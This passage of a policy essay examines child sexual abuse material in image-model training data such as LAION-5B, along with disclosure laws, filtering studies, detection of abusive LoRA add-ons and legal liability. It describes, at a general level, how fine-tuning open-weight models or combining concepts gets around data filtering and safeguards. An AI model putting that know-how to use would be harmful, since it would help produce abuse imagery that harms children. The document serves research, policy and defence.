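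CommonPool's curators had documented a privacy measure in which software found the faces in each image and the download tool blurred them by default. Hong and colleagues, who audited the dataset, estimate that the software missed at least 100 million real faces. They also found credit card and passport numbers, and an estimated 136,000 or more images of people's CVs. The curators described the blurring accurately, but anyone who read their description would have formed far too good an impression of the dataset. Hong's team could correct that impression only because they had the data.

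California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the developer of a generative AI system to post a description of its training data online. *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items the description must include, among them the sources or owners of the datasets, the period of collection, and whether the developer cleaned the data and for what purpose. Two of the items resemble the records in the table above, but they apply to whole datasets, so they wouldn't help anyone trace a particular picture. The section doesn't require developers to look for CSAM. A developer that had never checked could comply by describing whatever other cleaning it had done, or by stating that it had done none.

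Elon Musk's company xAI is suing to block California's AI training-transparency law, arguing that it compels speech and would expose trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law, objecting to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law stays in effect in the meantime. A group of AI researchers and policy organisations told the court that undisclosed training data can conceal illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They are right, but illegal material can also go unnoticed when the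 disclosure is vague. OpenAI's summary, for instance, sorts its data into broad groups, including public material, partners' data and synthetic data.

The European Union goes somewhat further. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum that summary must contain. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content* (2025), the template took effect on 2 August 2025 with a grace period. The trade news site PYMNTS reports that developers must describe how they removed illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. That is a more direct question than any of California's twelve, and a developer that did nothing would have to say so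 publicly or lie. But the template doesn't require developers to screen their data, only to report on screening.

The EU summary must also list all the large public datasets a developer used, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This could be the more useful provision for someone in Thiel's position, because an auditor who found CSAM in a public dataset could look up which developers had trained on it and tell them.

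The PROACTIV AI Data Act, the American bill on screening, is the only one of the three that deals mainly with finding CSAM. Its guidelines would cover both developers and the companies that collect data for them, according to the full text linked from LegiList. The guidelines would be voluntary, however, and Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) says only that the bill "would encourage" developers to act. The bill is still in committee, according to LegiList, and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

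The bill addresses a weakness in American law. Companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it, but they don't have to look for it. Amazon broke no rule by leaving out the source. A company that never scans its training data has nothing to report and gets no publicity. The bill would make looking less risky by protecting developers from lawsuits, except in cases of recklessness or gross negligence, but they could still choose not to look.

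## What do curators, developers and model hosts each owe?

Thiel held others besides LAION responsible. He told 404 Media that the study wasn't "some kind of gotcha" aimed at anyone, but that people had made "a lot of very important mistakes" from crawl to model. His report therefore makes recommendations to people who hold copies of LAION-5B, build new datasets, alter existing models or host models for download. Several of the organisations he had in mind replied that others were mainly responsible.

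### Curators

For new datasets, the Stanford Internet Observatory asks curators to check images against lists of known CSAM, using a tool such as PhotoDNA or working with a hotline. It says people who had already built training sets from LAION-5B should "delete them or work with intermediaries to clean the material", according to O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*.

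LAION built its index from Common Crawl's archive, and Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, told the AP that it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan and filter what it took. He was mostly right, although this position also suits Common Crawl. LAION took image addresses from the archived pages and then downloaded the pictures itself, so it was in a good position to check them.

LAION's defence was that it exists to advance research and offers "only links to content on the public web, with no images". But in the 2021 chat that 404 Media found, its lead engineer, Vencu, had guessed that even sharing a link to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) could count as illegal. 404 Media could not establish how American law treats such links. In Britain, Ofcom's guidance for online services covers them, according to Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the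 Age of AI*, though a research dataset isn't obviously a service of that kind. Whatever the law, LAION also supplied the tool for downloading the images, so it knew that its users would obtain them.

The research defence has a similar weakness, because LAION's advice to keep to academic use came with a licence that allowed anything.

In *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), Ritwik Gupta, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called for strict liability for releasing unvetted web-scale data. This would make curators answerable for the harm even if they had not been careless. He also criticised the academics who had approved the dataset. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had recommended accepting the LAION-5B paper after acknowledging that its authors would otherwise share the dataset elsewhere. The conference gave the paper a best-paper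 award.

Strict liability for releasing a dataset would fall on LAION but not on a company that trains on a private crawl of the same web. It would give curators another reason to publish nothing, which is the opposite of what Thiel wanted. More simply, the conference could have made a hotline check a condition of acceptance.

### Developers

Thiel told Hendrix that the "secondary lapse" came when developers chose to train the first Stable Diffusion models on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children.

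Image models can combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses, but none of the two together, can draw an astronaut on a horse. For the same reason, a model trained on adult pornography and family photographs may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. A developer who wants to remove that capability therefore has to exclude either the pornography or the family photographs, in addition to any CSAM.

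In their Safety by Design recommendations, the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human ask developers to filter children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow them, according to Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.

In response to Thiel's study, Stability AI said it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, then trained them further to reduce any remaining bad behaviour. OpenAI told the AP that it didn't use LAION's data. Google had trained its first Imagen model partly on LAION-400M, LAION-5B's smaller predecessor, but an audit of that dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and Google never released the model. This is close to what Thiel asks of developers, and Google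 did it more than a year before his study.

### Does filtering out children work?

Creţu and colleagues tested the Safety by Design recommendation in a paper accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children from the picture, the caption or both. On two hand-labelled samples, the best methods found 93.9% and 92.4% of the pictures of children. The method that found 93.9% also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

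The team then filtered two training sets and trained image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The best detector would have taken nearly 12,000 days to process the larger set, so the team used a faster one.

The researchers used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM and asked people to judge whether each generated picture showed such a child. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the researchers calculated how many attempts would raise this chance to 95%.

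| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of child images the filter found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child images left afterwards | about 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed after further training on pictures of children | one more than the unfiltered model | same as the unfiltered model |

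Twelve attempts is little obstacle, since it means that more than one attempt in five succeeded. Besides adding a few attempts, filtering made the children that the models drew look six to eight years older on average. It also had side effects, such as making the model trained on the larger dataset worse at drawing playgrounds.

A perfect filter wouldn't have solved the problem for models that people can download and alter. The researchers showed this with a version of Stable Diffusion and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training, so the training data could not have included the character. No prompt they tried produced it. After a little further training on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 attempts showed it wearing glasses.

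Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, and none to open-weight models. The conclusion about open-weight models seems solid because it doesn't depend on how good the filter is, but the one about closed models is less certain. The team used glasses as a crude substitute for sexual content and tested filtering on its own, whereas a company running a closed model can also check prompts and outputs. But commercial datasets are far larger, so the same filter would miss many more pictures of children.

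The study also tests only one way of separating the two ingredients. The team avoided the other, removing sexual content, because such content is harder to define. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 tried it by leaving out the images that LAION had rated most explicit, but other researchers later found that the model could still produce sexual images. Removing all images of people has worked better. The makers of GLIDE, an earlier model, did this and then couldn't get the model to draw people, but few customers want an image generator with that limitation.

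### What remains of the case for auditing

These results weaken one of Thiel's reasons for auditing, that models trained on CSAM carry its effects onward. If a model can still generate pictures of children after its developer has removed about nine in ten of them from the training data, removing a few thousand illegal pictures will do little to stop it from combining concepts it learned from other pictures. Nobody should present an audit for CSAM as a way of making a model safe.

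Thiel also worried that repeated copies of a picture might reinforce a particular victim's likeness, which the glasses experiment could not test. Research on other kinds of pictures suggests that models rarely reproduce training images almost exactly. Mai and colleagues cite a study that recovered only 109 near copies from 350,000 of the most duplicated images in a training set. But copying does seem to concentrate in duplicated images, the kind Thiel was worried about.

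Even if a model learns nothing from the illegal images in its training data, the victims still have an interest in having them removed, and a developer who downloads an unchecked dataset may still possess them. Thiel told Hendrix that the law was written for more deliberate conduct than having a thousand illegal images among almost six billion on someone's hard drives, and that "nobody's quite sure legally what that means". Screening the data is much cheaper than waiting for a court to resolve that uncertainty.

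### Hosts and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thiel thought most of the harm came from the models rather than the datasets. He called Stable Diffusion 1.5, a lightly filtered version from 2022, "a toxic base-level model" and wanted platforms to stop distributing models built on it unless someone had added safeguards. He told Hendrix there were probably thousands of these models.

Neither company behind Stable Diffusion 1.5 accepted much responsibility for it. Stability AI told 404 Media that Runway had released the model, and that Stability AI hosted only versions with filters. Runway left the model on Hugging Face for another eight months. It removed the model in August 2024, a day before LAION published its cleaned dataset, and called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator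 training source, researchers say*, the Berkeley researcher David Evan Harris had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still available. The timing suggests that his question contributed to the removal, though Runway didn't say so.

Thiel praised LAION's clean-up that week and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 would probably achieve less now. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63,288 add-ons for image models on a large hosting platform and found that only 4% were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while 69% were for the newer FLUX family. They counted files, not how often people use them, but a duty tied to one model will go out of date.

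Hugging Face described its duty as mostly reactive. It told 404 Media that users are responsible for what they upload, that its staff can't see a dataset before it is uploaded, and that it relies on automated scans, community moderation and reports. It added that a dataset of links is harder to check than one of images. This defense is fair but incomplete, because the complaint about LAION-5B that went unanswered for seven months was made through that reporting system. Thiel's report asked Hugging Face for better ways to report and remove links to abusive material.

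He was harsher about Civitai, a platform popular with people who make AI pornography. He told the AP that it lacked safety measures to stop people making images of children, and Civitai didn't respond to the AP's request for comment. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation without Generation* that the image generator on Civitai's website has since adopted concept unlearning, which alters a model to suppress a particular subject. But that protects only the website's generator. Civitai still relied on someone reporting harmful models to find them among those that users upload for others to download.

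### Checking uploads without making images

A host can't test a suspicious model by prompting it for illegal images, because making them is a crime in the United States and elsewhere. In 2023 Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested that platforms could fingerprint known abusive models, as they already do with images, and said that nobody was doing it. Fingerprinting would catch only copies of models already known to be abusive.

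Two studies from 2026 look for signs of abuse in the model itself. Both examine LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), the small add-on files people use to specialise an image model in a style, subject or person.

Suriyakumar, Portnoff and colleagues attach an add-on to its base model and feed in random noise instead of a prompt. They record how the model's inner layers respond, without turning the result into a picture. The add-on's signature is the mean over *m* noise samples, (1/*m*) Σ *H*(*νⱼ*), where *H*(*νⱼ*) is the average response to sample *νⱼ*. A simple classifier then compares that signature with those of add-ons whose purpose is known.

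The team tested this method on real add-ons made for CSAM, which it accessed through organisations authorised to hold them. It caught all 18 for one base model, all 34 for another and all 74 for a third. These samples are small, so the results are statistically compatible with long-run miss rates of about 15% for the first model and about 4% for the third.

The highest false-alarm rate was 4.21% of ordinary add-ons, on a base model where security restrictions limited the team to four noise samples. At that rate, a platform would wrongly flag over 4,000 of every 100,000 harmless uploads. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the results as near-perfect detection in real use. They also don't try to catch people who combine several add-ons that look harmless separately.

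Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, read the add-on's file without running the model. They calculated the direction in which the file pushes the model's output most strongly, and trained a classifier on add-ons with harmless subjects. The classifier scored 0.993 at telling whether an add-on had learned from faces of children, youths or adults, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. On 627 add-ons about unrelated things, such as birds and textures, it made no confident false identifications.

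That false-alarm figure looks much better, but it comes from an easier test, because Africa and colleagues used only harmless stand-ins. Their method can recognise an add-on that has learned to draw children, which is legal and common, but nobody has shown that it can recognise one made for abuse. Hosts could perhaps use this faster check to choose which uploads get the slower one. They would still need someone with legal authority to confirm the result, and Britain's new testing defence is not yet in operation.

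Even so, these methods change what people can reasonably ask of a host. In 2023 Civitai could have said that there was no lawful way to screen uploads for this purpose. Now a host could at least hold back flagged files until someone has reviewed them.

### Open models and computing power

Filtering does nothing lasting for open-weight models, but Thiel, who had long worked with open-source software, told Hendrix he disagreed with colleagues who thought nobody should release them. He accepted that a company running a closed model can fix problems more easily than one "handing out a raw model to the world". He proposed more openness about training data, for closed models as well.

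Inspecting training data deals better with what went into a model than with what people do with it afterwards. Someone who can inspect every training image still can't stop a stranger from training the model further at home. Thiel seems to concede that some open releases are unacceptable, since he demands that hosts stop offering certain models. His position is consistent if he means that developers may release models openly when they have taken enough care over the data and safeguards, but the Pokémon experiment suggests that care over the data won't be enough.

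Thiel also objected to laws that base a model's risk rating on its size or the computing power used to train it, as he thought the EU's AI Act did. He said the harm depends on what a model can do, and that making explicit images takes very little computing power. Gupta noted in early 2024 that an ordinary smartphone could generate a realistic image in under 12 seconds. Thiel is clearly right about this kind of harm, since a law that covered only the largest models would miss nearly all of it. But legislators chose those thresholds to address other dangers, and the Act also imposes duties for some smaller systems based on how people use them.

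### Who is legally responsible?

The most detailed answer so far concerns German criminal law. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), public prosecutors and legal scholars separately analysed a series of hypothetical cases, then resolved their disagreements. They agreed that the main offender is the user who generates the material. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only if they acted with intent, which includes knowingly accepting the risk and excludes mere carelessness.

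A provider's liability therefore depends largely on the safeguards it had in place. State-of-the-art safeguards make a conviction unlikely, while missing or outdated ones may be evidence that the provider accepted the risk. For a downloadable model, the safeguards are assessed as of the time the user downloads it, so a developer who leaves an old model online can't rely on what was normal at its release. Terms of use that forbid CSAM don't protect the provider, and a prosecutor could even use them as evidence that the provider saw the danger. If someone else has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last.

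Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend clean training data as one safeguard, which gives developers a legal reason to do what Thiel asks. His study may have increased their legal exposure, since a developer who trained on the original LAION-5B after December 2023 could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. LAION is also German, but the analysis covers people who provide models and leaves open whether a curator would be liable.

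British and American laws against abusive image generators also mostly depend on purpose. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, possess or distribute a generator produced with the intention of creating CSAM. The offence would seem not to cover a general-purpose model that is merely capable of creating it, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Texas and Tennessee have comparable laws, but there is no federal one. Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions yet under these laws in either country.

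The law could also treat a model trained on CSAM as CSAM itself. American law already covers stored data that someone can convert into an illegal image. Gupta thinks this law probably doesn't cover a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and wants Congress to change that. But weights usually don't turn back into one particular picture the way a compressed file does, as the rarity of near copies shows.

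Anyone who accuses a developer of training on CSAM also has to prove it. Statistical tests can estimate whether a model was trained on a given picture, but Mai and colleagues report that these tests don't consistently reach the very low false positive rate a court would need. The tests work better on small add-ons than on large models. For a large model, the best evidence would be the dataset itself or the developer's records of what was in it.
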